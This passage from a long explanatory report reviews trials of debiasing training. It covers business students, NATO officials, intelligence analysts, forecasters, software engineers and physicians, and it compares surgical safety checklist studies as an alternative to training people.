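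To find out whether a course does more than this, researchers need to test people who don't know they are taking a test. Among classroom studies, Fong, Krantz and Nisbett came closest with a telephone survey, and found effects of 0.26 to 0.48. Bishop's students, who answered questions in a familiar format from a teacher they knew, showed effects of 0.91 to 2.01 on the four rules where they improved. The courses were very different, so disguising the test can't explain the whole gap. But the smaller figures are probably the better guide to how people reason after they leave the classroom.

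## Trials with business students, forecasters and security officials

In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tested graduate students at HEC Paris, a French business school, for confirmation bias using a business case that looked like ordinary coursework. The school had offered the students a free computer game that it said could improve their decisions as managers, and all but two of 318 volunteered to play. They had to solve the case in one of their regular classes, and nobody told them it was connected to the game. The researchers compared students who had already played the game with those who had not.

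Students spent 80 to 100 minutes playing the game about the missing neighbour, which had reduced confirmation bias in the laboratory. It teaches players to look for evidence that would prove them wrong. For example, someone who thinks honey made a cake turn out well should bake it again without the honey and change nothing else.

### A race on a cold day

The case is modelled on the Challenger launch. Each student runs a car racing team and must decide whether to race on a cold day. Withdrawing has a large and certain cost, while racing pays well unless the engine fails. As with the shuttle's O-rings, the failures seem unrelated to temperature until a student compares them with the races without failures, which are on a separate graph. The comparison shows that the engine will almost certainly fail in the cold.

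The researchers excluded 26 students who might have known the case, leaving 290. Of the 108 untrained students, 78 chose to race (72.2%), compared with 107 of the 182 trained students (58.8%). The gap is 13.4 percentage points, so trained students were about 19% less likely to make the worse choice (13.4 ÷ 72.2). The abstract of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* as first printed gives 29%, which doesn't follow from these percentages. The abstract on the website of the Association for Psychological Science, which publishes the journal, now gives 19%.

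If the game caused the 13.4-point gap, it changed the decision of about one student in seven or eight. The estimate is rough because there were so few students, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 25 points. Most of the trained students still chose to race.

### Whether keener students came first

The researchers did not assign the training at random. Students chose from sessions spread over 20 days, and whether they played the training game before or after the case depended on the date they chose. Students who sign up early may be better organised or more thoughtful. The trained group scored higher on a test of reflection with puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem, averaging 2.44 out of 3 compared with 2.18. They took that test after the game, so the game may have made them more reflective, or more reflective students may have chosen earlier sessions.

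Sellier and colleagues checked for this in two ways. They adjusted for reflection scores, grades, work experience and other differences, and the effect remained about as large. They also compared only students who had played within a few days before or after the case. Students who played the day before should be much like those who played the day after, so if the gap came mainly from differences in character, it should shrink as the window narrows.

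| When students played | Students | Untrained who chose to race | Trained who chose to race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any time | 290 | 72.2% | 58.8% |
| Within 3 days of the case | 94 | 72.7% | 48.0% |
| Within 2 days | 75 | 76.0% | 48.0% |
| Within 1 day | 50 | 85.7% | 50.0% |

The gap grew instead. This is decent evidence that the game had some effect, though judging by the percentages, the narrowest window contained only 14 untrained students.

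The same figures leave it unclear how long the effect lasted. Among students who had played in the three days before the case, 48% chose to race. Among those who had played earlier, the figure works out at about 63%. The difference could be due to chance, but it is what one would expect if much of the benefit disappeared within days. The researchers instead compared trained students who had played up to 11 days before the case (56.8% chose to race) with those who had played 43 to 52 days before (63.2%), and found no significant difference. But the second group had only 57 students, and their result is not clearly different from that of the untrained students either.

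### Better judgement or more caution

Withdrawing was both the correct answer and the cautious one, so students would also have done well if the game had only made them more timid. The trained students were less confident in their decisions. When the researchers accounted for confidence, the effect of training was still statistically significant, but only just. That adjustment did not account for dislike of risk, which is different from being unsure of an answer.

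In their written reasons, trained students gave fewer arguments for racing (1.45 on average, compared with 2.07) but not significantly more against it. They also paid no more attention to temperature, although the solution depends on it. They seem to have become less inclined to build a case for racing, which is one part of avoiding confirmation bias, but there is little sign that they got better at finding evidence against it. A second case in which the data favoured racing would have shown whether they could also recognise when racing was worth the risk.

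Sellier and colleagues call their study a field experiment because the students were in their normal surroundings, with no reminder of bias. That makes it a better test of transfer than a questionnaire straight after a lesson. But the exercise tested one step of a real decision, reading the available evidence fairly, and did so under easy conditions. The students knew that no engine would fail, worked alone without pressure from a customer or a manager, and had all the data, which the Challenger engineers did not.

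### Officials who were 90% sure

National security officials make decisions that can kill, and they are more overconfident than the students' results would suggest. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) analysed 63,130 judgements by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. They were attending advanced courses at four institutions, including the US National War College and the NATO Defense College. In most classes, more than 90% of the officials took part, so the results don't come only from people who enjoy this kind of exercise.

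Each official read 30 to 40 statements and gave the probability that each was true. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. When officials put the probability at 90%, the statement was true about 57% of the time. At 95% it was true 62% of the time, and at 10% it was true 32%. Even when they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. A group of 775 people recruited online, who answered the same questions as one of the classes, did about as badly.

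The officials were also too ready to believe the statements they read. Friedman asked some of them how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others about the reverse. The two average answers should add up to about 100%, but across 280 such questions they added up to 110%. An official who asks only whether a rival state is building a weapon, and not what else the evidence could mean, may therefore overestimate the chance that it is.

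The average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of officials scored worse than the 0.250 they would have got by answering 50% every time. The officials had some knowledge, since the statements they rated as more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence worsened their scores by more than this knowledge improved them.

### A two-minute briefing

Friedman then tested whether a short briefing could reduce overconfidence. He randomly assigned 689 officials to read it before the survey, while 643 others went straight to the questions. The briefing explained that earlier officials had been overconfident, included a graph of their results and said that nearly all of them would have scored better with less certainty. Officials spent an average of two minutes reading it.

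The officials who read the briefing had an average Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others. The difference is about a quarter of a standard deviation and is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the average official who read the briefing would still have done better by answering 50% to everything, which gives a score of 0.250.

Greater caution accounted for 91% of the improvement. The officials' answers had been 28 percentage points away from 50% on average, and the briefing reduced this to 23. Moving answers closer to 50% can improve the score even of someone who has learned nothing about the subject. For statements that are true 57% of the time, answering 85% instead of 90% improves the Brier score from about 0.354 to 0.324. But the best single answer, 57%, scores about 0.245, which is hardly better than the 0.25 for answering 50%.

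Learning to say "I don't know" is still useful, since an official who is wrongly certain may stop looking for evidence. But the officials took only one survey, so Friedman could not tell whether the effect lasted beyond that sitting. He suggests that if it fades quickly, organisations could build such briefings into existing staff routines. The survey also recorded quick guesses about facts that officials were not allowed to look up. Friedman points out that people put less effort into a survey than into a real decision, though he argues that first impressions still influence their later conclusions.

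### When less confidence is the wrong lesson

Analysts who write real intelligence reports may instead be underconfident. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored more than 1,500 forecasts that a strategic intelligence unit made over about six years and found them well calibrated. According to *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, the remaining bias was underconfidence, and making the forecasts more extreme would have removed much of it. Friedman notes that smaller studies of American intelligence judgements found overconfidence on some subjects and underconfidence on others.

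The contrast with Friedman's officials probably comes partly from the setting. An analyst has time to research a forecast and a reason to hedge if a confident mistake would bring blame. A briefing that tells everyone to be less certain would improve the officials' quick guesses but make underconfident forecasts like these worse. Suppose an analyst says 75% about events that happen 90% of the time. If a course persuades them to say 65% instead, their Brier score worsens from about 0.11 to about 0.15.

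A course for Canadian intelligence analysts produced this kind of harm. In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel (2024) tested 70 analysts before and after a commercial course. It takes three to four hours and consists of six video lessons with practice tests and feedback. In one technique, people choose between two imaginary bets: winning $1,000 if their answer is right, or spinning a wheel that pays $1,000 with a probability equal to their stated confidence. Someone who is 90% sure but would rather spin the wheel should lower their stated confidence. People also learn to assume that their answer is wrong and explain why.

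The tests used two kinds of question about the populations of large cities. In one, analysts gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true figure. They were badly overconfident before the course, and their ranges improved greatly afterwards (d = 1.17). In the other, they said whether one city was larger than another and how sure they were. They were already underconfident on these questions before the course, which made them more so (d = 0.37).

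Averaged across the two tasks, analysts' overconfidence fell from 21 percentage points before the course to 1 after it. This average overstates the improvement, because overconfidence on one task cancelled underconfidence on the other. Analysts who improved more on one task did not tend to improve more on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly lowered confidence and did not teach people to judge when they were likely to be right.

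The study had no control group, so practice at the tests could explain some of the change. Participants took the second test an average of only about two days after the course. But the researchers had no connection with the company that sells the course, which is an advantage over most studies of training. An intelligence organisation that already used the course had asked for the evaluation. If the trial had included only the range questions, the results would have encouraged the organisation to train everyone.

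### An hour of training for forecasters

The Good Judgment Project provides better evidence that training can do more than make people cautious. Between 2011 and 2015, this university team competed in four forecasting tournaments sponsored by US intelligence agencies. Each lasted most of a year and had 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. Volunteers chose which questions to answer and could update their forecasts as news came in.

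*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports the results of randomly assigning some of the project's forecasters to training that took less than an hour. In the first year, one version of the training taught probability, including how to start from the frequency of similar past events, average several independent estimates and watch for common biases. The other taught people to question their assumptions and imagine the best and worst cases. Later versions combined the two and added advice on politics, such as finding out who holds power and what they want.

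The tournaments used the original form of the Brier score, which runs from 0 to 2. For a yes-or-no question it is double the score that Friedman used, so always answering 50% earns 0.50.

| Tournament | Forecasters | Untrained | Trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 384 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% (probability), 11% (scenarios) |
| Year 2 | 399 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| Year 3 | 213 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
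| Year 4 | 233 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

The trained forecasters did better every year. The paper's abstract gives the range as 6% to 11%, but the figure for the second year was 12%. The effects were between about 0.3 and 0.6 standard deviations, measured against the variation between forecasters on the same questions. They also lasted longer than those in the other trials. Trained forecasters were ahead at both the beginning and end of each tournament, although the untrained ones had improved with practice too.

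People who returned stayed in the same group as before, so the four tournaments are not quite separate experiments. Among newcomers, the improvements in the last three years were 10%, 3% and 7%, and none was statistically significant by itself. The analysis also left out anyone who had tried 30 questions or fewer. If the training discouraged some weaker forecasters from continuing, this exclusion would make the trained group look better than it was.

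### Why the trained forecasters did better

The project's other analyses found that training reduced overconfidence and also helped people distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't, an improvement that more caution can't produce.

One possible explanation is that people learned to look for comparisons. When asked whether a president will fall within six months, someone might think first about the latest protests. A forecaster who uses a comparison class starts with how often presidents in similar positions have fallen within six months, then adjusts for the protests. In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which lessons they had used, and their forecasts were most accurate when they had used comparison classes. Using the political advice was not linked to better forecasts.

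Forecasters chose when to use comparison classes, and may have used them more on questions with plenty of history, so these links don't show that comparison classes caused the improvement. Such links can be very misleading. For example, forecasts that drew on reviews of past mistakes were much less accurate, probably because people review their mistakes after they have done badly.

The training may also have helped by getting people to return to questions more often, which let them take account of new information. In all four years, trained forecasters made more forecasts per question than the others, and in the third year they made 4.27 compared with 1.90. Chang and colleagues estimate that these extra forecasts explained part of the benefit in the first and third years, but they found no clear sign of this in the other two. If the extra forecasts explain much of the benefit, training would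 help less with a decision that people make once and can't revise.

The forecasters' results also look much better than those of Friedman's officials. Events that the forecasters called 95% likely happened about 85% of the time, compared with 62% for the officials. But the forecasters could pick their questions and look up information, and they spent about four hours a week on the tournament. They were volunteers, mostly men with some graduate education, who wanted to improve. A busy official sent on a compulsory course might gain less from the same lesson.

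### How close the trials came to a real decision

The four trials are realistic in different ways. Friedman's officials most resemble the people who hold power over dangerous technology, but of all the participants, they had the task furthest from their real work. The forecasters faced real uncertainty about wars and weapons, and their answers were scored against what actually happened, so the test could not be designed to favor the training. Only the business students had to choose between two actions, but the race they were deciding about was imaginary.

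| Trial | How the researchers compared people | Judgement measured | Longest time after training | What depended on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sellier and colleagues | By date of training | A choice in a business case | 52 days | A class exercise |
| Friedman | At random | Statements about world affairs | The same sitting | Personal feedback |
| Kelly and Mandel | Before and after the course | City populations | Usually a few days | Nothing |
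| Chang and colleagues | At random | Real events | Most of a year | A place in the rankings |

None of these trials measured the consequences of an actual high-stakes decision. The tournament questions were about high-stakes issues, but the trial did not track what any government did with the forecasts.

A better probability helps only if it leads someone to act differently. Suppose a commander will order a raid on a suspected weapons store only if officials are at least 80% sure that the weapons are there. That threshold makes sense if a mistaken raid is four times as bad as a missed opportunity. The officials say 90%, but as in Friedman's survey, such claims are true only 57% of the time. Over 100 such raids, 43 would be mistakes, which are as bad as 172 missed opportunities. With accurate probabilities, the commander would call off all 100 raids and miss 57 opportunities, which is about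 a third as much harm. If a briefing lowers the officials' answer only to 85%, their Brier scores improve but the commander still orders every raid.

Being cautious about one's conclusions can reduce safety when the people who warn of a danger have to prove it, as the Challenger engineers did. A course that taught everyone to be less certain would have weakened the engineers' case as well as the managers' confidence.

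## Trials with software engineers and physicians

Software engineers often must estimate how long a job will take before they know much about it. *An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers* (Shepperd, Mair and Jørgensen, 2018) describes an experiment in which a client guessed that a project would take two months but admitted having no experience with software. The guess still strongly affected the developers' estimates. In another experiment, a customer's expectations strongly influenced developers, but they denied this or said the influence was small.

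### Anchored estimates of one's own speed

Shepperd and colleagues tested whether a workshop could weaken anchoring. They asked 410 professional developers from 15 companies in seven countries how many lines of code an hour they had written on their last project. About half, chosen at random, first had to say whether the figure was less than 200, and the rest whether it was more than 1. Just before this task, 118 of the developers had attended a two-to-three-hour workshop on bias, which covered anchoring and included an exercise with some personal feedback. The other 292 came from earlier experiments without a workshop.

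The table gives the estimates, in lines per hour, of the 272 developers in the main comparison.

| First question | Median, no workshop | Median, workshop | Average, no workshop | Average, workshop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 200? | 100 | 30 | 93 | 38 |
| More than 1? | 10 | 10 | 19 | 13 |

Without the workshop, the median estimate was ten times as high after the high number as after the low one, and with the workshop it was still three times as high. The gap between the averages shrank by two thirds, from 74 lines to 25.

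The abstract gives an effect size (d) of 1.19 for the anchors and 0.72 for the workshop. The second figure is the difference between developers who attended the workshop and those who didn't, whichever number they had seen first, so the two figures don't mean that anchoring fell from 1.19 to 0.72.

The workshop also covered overconfidence, so it may have just made people more modest about their speed. Average estimates made after seeing the low number fell by 31%. If estimates made after seeing the high number had fallen by the same proportion, they would have averaged 64 lines, but they averaged 38. General modesty therefore probably explains only part of the change.

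The researchers assigned the anchors at random, but they did not randomise who took the workshop. Average estimates varied between countries, from 15 lines in the UK to 75 in Nepal. Shepperd and colleagues left out the UK, Nepal and Vietnam for this reason, but only two of the four remaining countries, Poland and Ukraine, had both developers who took the workshop and developers who did not. Some of the workshop's apparent benefit could therefore come from differences between countries or companies.

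Nobody knew how fast the developers had worked, so the study can't show that the lower estimates were more accurate. This matters because the developers in METR's trial misjudged how AI affected their speed even without an anchor. The test also came straight after the workshop, and Shepperd and colleagues acknowledge that the workshop's effect may not last.

### Redesigning a familiar system

*Debiasing Architectural Decision-Making* (Borowa, Rebouças de Almeida and Wiese, 2025) studied a more complicated task, software architecture, which is the choice of a system's main parts and how they fit together. The participants were 16 students and 20 practitioners, in pairs who had worked on the same system. The students had built theirs for a course, while the practitioners discussed real systems from their companies, in fields such as finance, retail and government.

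Both members of each pair first explained their system and drew a diagram of it. One, chosen at random, then took a workshop of about an hour while the other had a break. After a break long enough for a meal, each, out of the other's hearing, spent up to half an hour suggesting improvements to the system while thinking aloud.

The workshop taught three techniques:

- propose several solutions before settling on one
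- name at least one drawback of a solution, such as an expensive licence
- name at least one risk, meaning something that might or might not go wrong, such as a server receiving too many requests

The first two were mainly meant to counter anchoring, though the first was also meant to counter confirmation bias. The third was meant to counter optimism bias, the tendency to overestimate the chance of a good outcome.

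To measure bias, the researchers recorded what people said and looked for three kinds of statement. They counted anchoring when someone favoured a solution without giving facts or mentioning alternatives. They counted confirmation bias when someone saw a problem but refused to discuss changing the design, for example because the team had already settled on it. They counted optimism when someone claimed that a change would "surely" speed up the system, without considering its drawbacks. One researcher split the transcripts into separate decisions and shuffled them within each pair. A second coded them without knowing who was speaking, and a third checked the coding.

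The first two pairs, all practitioners, took part in a pilot in which partners talked together. One participant held back opinions because their partner, a superior, dominated the discussion. The researchers then changed the procedure and left the pilot out of their statistics, which cover eight pairs of students and eight of practitioners. The table shows the average number of statements per person.

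| Type of statement | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Confirmation bias | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| Optimism bias | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| Unbiased arguments for or against a solution | 8.1 | 16.5 |

The falls in anchoring and optimism were barely statistically significant. If the workshop had no effect, falls as large as these would each happen by chance about 4% of the time. The researchers tested only for falls, and a test for changes in either direction would have doubled that figure to about 8%. One untrained practitioner made 23 of the 50 optimistic statements in the untrained group. The fall in confirmation bias could easily be due to chance. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* suggests that correcting confirmation bias often takes more demanding methods, such as searching for evidence against one's favourite explanation.

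The evidence that the mix of arguments changed is stronger. On average, 50% of an untrained person's arguments were biased, compared with 23% of a trained person's, and the trained partner had the lower share in 14 of the 16 pairs. In one of the two exceptions, the trained partner was a student who had already read Daniel Kahneman's bestseller on cognitive bias and was confident they knew the subject. In the other, the trained partner was a practitioner who discussed 19 decisions in the half hour, while the untrained partner discussed nine.

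### Why practitioners seemed more biased

Untrained practitioners averaged about 16 instances of bias each, and untrained students about five. Borowa and colleagues suggest that practitioners become attached to systems they have spent years improving and must sell to customers. A student can criticise a finished course project without risking a reputation or losing a client.

But the practitioners also talked much more. The eight untrained practitioners made 188 arguments for or against a solution, compared with 65 from the eight untrained students. The biased share averaged about half in both groups, so the practitioners may have been no more biased per argument. By this measure, the workshop seems to have helped students at least as much as practitioners, since the biased share fell by 31 percentage points among students and 24 among practitioners.

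### Better arguments or better systems

The workshop taught people to mention alternatives, and the raters treated a failure to mention them as a sign of anchoring. Someone who had immediately settled on a database could therefore look less anchored by naming two others before recommending it, even without seriously considering them. Naming them might still be useful, because a colleague could then ask about them.

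Nobody built the proposed improvements or measured whether they made the systems faster, cheaper or more reliable. The untrained partners had no alternative lesson, so an hour's discussion of design that never mentioned bias might have helped as much. The study also ended within a day or so of the training, so whether the effect lasted is unknown.

An earlier study shows why the number of sound arguments matters when interpreting such results. In *Debiasing architectural decision-making* (Borowa, Jarek and colleagues, 2022), 44 master's students in 12 teams designed one system before an hour-long workshop and a different one after it. The researchers counted 558 instances of bias before and 552 after, but the biased share of arguments fell from 54% to 36% because the students gave more sound ones.

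For example, if a team makes ten biased arguments and ten sound ones, 50% of its arguments are biased. Adding eight sound arguments lowers that share to 36%, but the team has still made ten biased arguments and may base its design on one of them. The added arguments could outweigh that one, or the team could ignore them.

The 2022 study had no untrained teams for comparison, so practice on the first design could also explain the improvement. In that study, one member of each team had to listen for unjustified dismissals of new ideas, but the teams rarely did this, so in 2025 the researchers taught people to list several solutions instead. Both studies suggest that an hour of practice can improve how people argue about a design, but only the 2025 study provides evidence that they make fewer biased statements.

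### Teaching doctors to catch their own mistakes

A diagnosis is easier to score than a software design, and the harm from a wrong diagnosis is well known. *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* (Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate that doctors get 10% to 15% of diagnoses wrong, and a British study in which missed or late diagnoses accounted for half of the malpractice claims from primary care.

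Pat Croskerry, a Canadian medical educator, has been a leading advocate of teaching doctors about bias. Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede called debiasing an essential skill for reducing diagnostic failures. One method is a cognitive forcing strategy, a rule that makes a doctor stop and check for a particular bias. For example, a doctor who finds a broken bone on an X-ray might always look for a second injury before moving on.

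In *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning* (2014), Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues tested this method with 191 final-year medical students at McMaster University in Canada. In a 90-minute seminar, 145 of the students learned about two mistakes: stopping the search after one diagnosis, and choosing a common disease because it comes to mind easily. They practised on example cases and got feedback as a group. The other 46 had that time for private study. More than three weeks later, all 191 had to diagnose six relevant cases in an ordinary exam.

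The seminar made no measurable difference. In cases with two problems, 52% of the trained students looked for the second, compared with 48% of the others. In cases where the right answer was an uncommon disease, 45% of both groups found it. The students were already willing to look for a second problem, but they couldn't tell when there was one. In cases with only one problem, 64% of the trained students and 77% of the others reported a second.

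The trial was not randomised, because the first eight groups of students to arrive had the training and the next three didn't. It was also too small to rule out a modest benefit. It had an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 20 percentage points, but could easily have missed one of five or ten. The researchers suggest that experienced doctors might benefit more than students, because doctors rely more on quick impressions.

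In *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, O’Sullivan and Schofield (2019) randomly assigned doctors and medical students to solve ten online cases with or without a checklist called SLOW. The checklist prompted them to ask whether they were sure, what might be missing, whether the opposite could be true and what the worst case would be. Those with the checklist got an average of 2.8 cases right, compared with 3.1 for those without it.

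About three quarters of the people who started gave incomplete or unusable answers, which left 76 for the analysis instead of the planned 168 or so. Even with this smaller sample, the 95% interval excludes the gain of about one correct case that the researchers had hoped for. It runs from 0.94 fewer correct cases with the checklist to 0.45 more. The checklist didn't make people noticeably slower, so some may have clicked through the prompts without thinking about them.

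In separate interviews, doctors and students who had used SLOW said they liked it, and the researchers thought it made the users' reasoning more careful and their treatment plans safer. This contrasts with the trial's results, which is a reason to be wary of judging courses by how useful they feel.

Two other experiments had better results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial by Jenkins in which mental health professionals learned about errors in diagnosing bipolar disorder in children, then made fewer mistakes on written cases designed to provoke those errors. *10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences* cites a study by Chew and colleagues that was not fully randomised. Final-year students who had learned about bias did better than others on five such cases. But Smith and Slack gave trainee family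 doctors a workshop on bias and found no improvement in supervisors' ratings of the trainees' diagnoses.

### Why the reviews disagree

According to AHRQ PSNet, a patient-safety website run by a US government agency, a 2016 review found that cognitive forcing and guided reflection consistently help. The site's *Debiasing health-related judgments and decision making* (2018) describes another review in which most debiasing attempts at least partly succeeded. But O'Sullivan and Schofield note that a review that reached this conclusion included only 13 studies of health professionals, and that the studies varied widely in quality.

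BestBETs, a collection of short evidence reviews for emergency doctors, addressed the narrower question of whether teaching emergency doctors and medical students about bias reduces their errors. Its search returned 615 papers, but only two were relevant, including Sherbino's trial. Differences in scope therefore explain some of the apparent disagreement between the reviews. The evidence seems favourable when reviewers include many methods and outcomes, but little of it remains when they consider only whether lessons about bias lead to fewer wrong diagnoses.

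Newer publications have not filled this gap in the evidence. *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing* (Ginsburg, 2025) presents a lecture for new emergency doctors and describes the research on such teaching as mixed but leaning towards a benefit. *Cognitive Biases and Heuristics in Surgical Settings* lists 38 biases and mental shortcuts, but only two of the studies it covers dealt with remedies. *Cognitive biases in nursing students' clinical decision-making* reports that five of 77 studies on bias tested a remedy. According to *Two decades of diagnostic safety research*, researchers have studied doctors' thinking mainly in experiments and simulations. Even a clear success in those settings would not show whether patients benefited.

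### Bias or missing knowledge

One explanation for the null results is that bias causes fewer wrong diagnoses than critics believe. Studies of malpractice claims and patient files have found reasoning errors in about three quarters of mistakes, and Ginsburg attributes medical errors largely to faulty thinking rather than lack of knowledge. But reasoning errors can come from missing knowledge as well as bias.

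Hindsight can also inflate the figures. In 2016, Laura Zwaan and colleagues asked experts on diagnostic error to look for biases in accounts of how doctors had handled patients with two equally likely diagnoses. The experts hardly agreed on which biases were present, and they found about twice as many when told that the doctor had chosen the wrong diagnosis, although the doctor's reasoning was the same.

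An earlier study by Zwaan's group avoided this problem by reviewing the records of consecutive patients with lung disease, including those whose doctors had made no error. This is much closer to a fair comparison than an inquiry that starts from disasters. The study found signs that insufficient knowledge had contributed to poor care, but no evidence that bias had caused the errors.

Geoffrey Norman, a psychologist and one of Sherbino's co-authors, is among those who think that missing knowledge matters more than quick, biased impressions. In several experiments, doctors told to be careful and thorough were no more accurate than doctors told to hurry. In another, doctors in training could review cases they had diagnosed quickly. They had got half of them wrong, but changed only 8% of the wrong diagnoses. Slowing down should help if biased impressions are the main problem, but it does little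 for doctors who lack the knowledge to recognize their mistakes.

This evidence doesn't show that bias is harmless, because a doctor who spends extra time defending a first idea can make the same mistake as one who decides quickly. Experiments that try to provoke bias have had mixed results. In *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning*, the way a case was presented affected whether emergency doctors thought of a particular diagnosis, but time pressure did not. In *The impact of the framing effect on performance in a simulated emergency*, the wording of a handover did not affect how quickly doctors reached the right diagnosis. Only a third of them resolved the emergency correctly, which suggests that many lacked knowledge or practice.

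### Using knowledge to resist bias

Mamede, who had argued alongside Croskerry for debiasing, later tested whether knowledge of diseases could protect doctors from bias. Mamede and colleagues randomly assigned 91 doctors in specialist training in Brazil to a two-hour exercise on diseases that cause either jaundice or chronic diarrhoea. The doctors diagnosed written cases, listed the findings for and against each possible disease, and identified those that best distinguished the diseases. They then compared their lists with experts' lists. The exercise included no teaching about bias.

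A week later, each doctor read a case of either hepatitis or inflammatory bowel disease. The researchers meant it to mislead the doctors on three of the next six cases, which resembled it but had other causes. The table shows the average scores, where 1 means every diagnosis was right.

| | Trained on this group of diseases | Not trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| After a misleading case | 0.40 | 0.24 |
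| Without a misleading case | 0.41 | 0.36 |

The misleading case hurt only the doctors who had not studied the relevant diseases. Among doctors who saw the case, training raised scores by 0.16 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.27). Among those who did not see it, the difference was small and could easily be due to chance. The experiment supports both sides, because a recent case biased the untrained doctors' judgement, but knowledge of the diseases protected the others. The protection was far from complete, since even the trained doctors scored only about 0.4.

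Guided reflection is hard to classify as either a general reasoning technique or an application of medical knowledge. A doctor writes down the evidence for and against a first diagnosis, then does the same for the alternatives. This resembles the advice to "consider the opposite", but it works only if the doctor knows the alternatives and which symptoms distinguish them. In experiments, it has helped doctors in training with complex cases, while it has helped medical students mainly with simple ones. In another comparison, a checklist of questions about bias did not improve diagnoses, but a list of 25 diseases that could explain the symptoms did.

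If bias causes most errors, a short general course could help doctors in every specialty, and perhaps engineers too. If most errors come from missing knowledge, it would be better for teachers to drill people on situations that look alike but need different responses, with feedback from experts. This training takes longer. In Mamede's experiment, two hours of work covered only one group of diseases, and the benefit did not extend to the other group.

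The same applies to the engineers in Borowa's workshop, who could list alternatives and risks only if they knew of some. For established systems, experienced colleagues can supply that knowledge. With a new technology, there may be no experts who have it, as with the lithium-7 in the Castle Bravo bomb. People may then be able to learn only general habits in advance, such as asking what could be wrong, but the medical trials give little reason to expect much from those habits alone.

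## Changing how decisions are made instead of training the people who make them

A doctor who has learned about bias still has to remember the lesson when treating a patient. A well-designed procedure can remove the need to remember. For example, many cash machines return the card before the money, so even distracted customers rarely leave without their card.

People can do the same for each other. Suppose surgeons know they should give antibiotics shortly before the first cut, but forget in 20% of operations. A nurse starts asking about antibiotics before each operation, but forgets to ask in 10% of them. If the two lapses are unrelated, patients go without antibiotics in only 2% of operations, even though the surgeons are as forgetful as before and nobody has had to notice a flaw in their own thinking.

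Anyone in the room can check whether the patient has had the drug, which helps. Doctors using the SLOW checklist answered questions about whether they were sure and what they might be missing. They could answer honestly and still be wrong, and the checklist did not improve their diagnoses.

### Surgical checklists

In 2008 the World Health Organization introduced a 19-item checklist for surgery. The team stops before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Staff confirm details aloud, such as the patient's identity, the antibiotics and the number of sponges. They also introduce themselves and say what problems they expect.

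*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients before and after eight hospitals adopted the checklist and found that the death rate fell by nearly half. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) made a similar comparison across the province and found little change.

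| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8, in eight countries | 101, in one province |
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths before and after | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
| Complications before and after | 11.0% and 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82% |
| How hospitals adopted the checklist | As volunteers, with a local leader and visits from the researchers | Under a government plan to publish how often each hospital used it |

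The fall in deaths in Ontario was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, so a useful benefit is still possible. If the checklists caused the whole fall, they prevented about 64 deaths in three months. But the study was large enough to make it very unlikely that they halved the death rate.

Ontario's patients had easier operations on the whole. A fifth had eye surgery, and about 61% went home the same day, compared with about 10% in the eight hospitals. But even among Ontario patients who stayed in hospital, the death rate fell only from 1.71% to 1.58%, so easier operations don't explain the difference in results.

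Some of the eight hospitals also had more to fix than others. In one, patients received antibiotics on time in 30% of operations before the checklist and 96% afterwards, while surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. At another hospital, staff were already taking all six safety steps that the researchers tracked in 94% of operations. That figure did not change, but complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The team briefings may have helped, but so may chance or the staff's knowledge that they were part of a study.

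Ontario's staff may also have used the checklist less carefully. Hospitals there reported using it in at least 98% of operations from mid-2010. Lucian Leape, a patient-safety expert at Harvard, doubted such figures in comments reprinted in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. In a Dutch hospital where the checklist was compulsory, staff completed it fully in only 39% of operations. Nearly all the Ontario hospitals told Urbach and colleagues that they had run some educational programme, but the province did not require formal team training.

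Deaths in that Dutch hospital fell only among patients whose checklists were complete. This is weaker evidence for completing the checklist than it looks, because staff are more likely to skip items when a patient is bleeding to death. Incomplete checklists would then be associated with deaths they did not cause.

Neither the eight-hospital study nor the Ontario study had a control group, so other changes in the hospitals could have affected both results. In *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues used a stronger design, drawing lots to decide when each of five surgical specialties in two Norwegian hospitals would adopt the checklist. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% when staff used all three parts of it. When the researchers included operations in which staff skipped some or all of the checklist, the rate was still about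 12.4%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which could be due to chance.

The Norwegian trial randomised only five groups, and the mix of patients changed. Orthopaedic operations rose from 33% of the total before the checklist to 55% afterwards. The benefit remained when the researchers adjusted for this, but with so few groups the result depends heavily on the adjustment.

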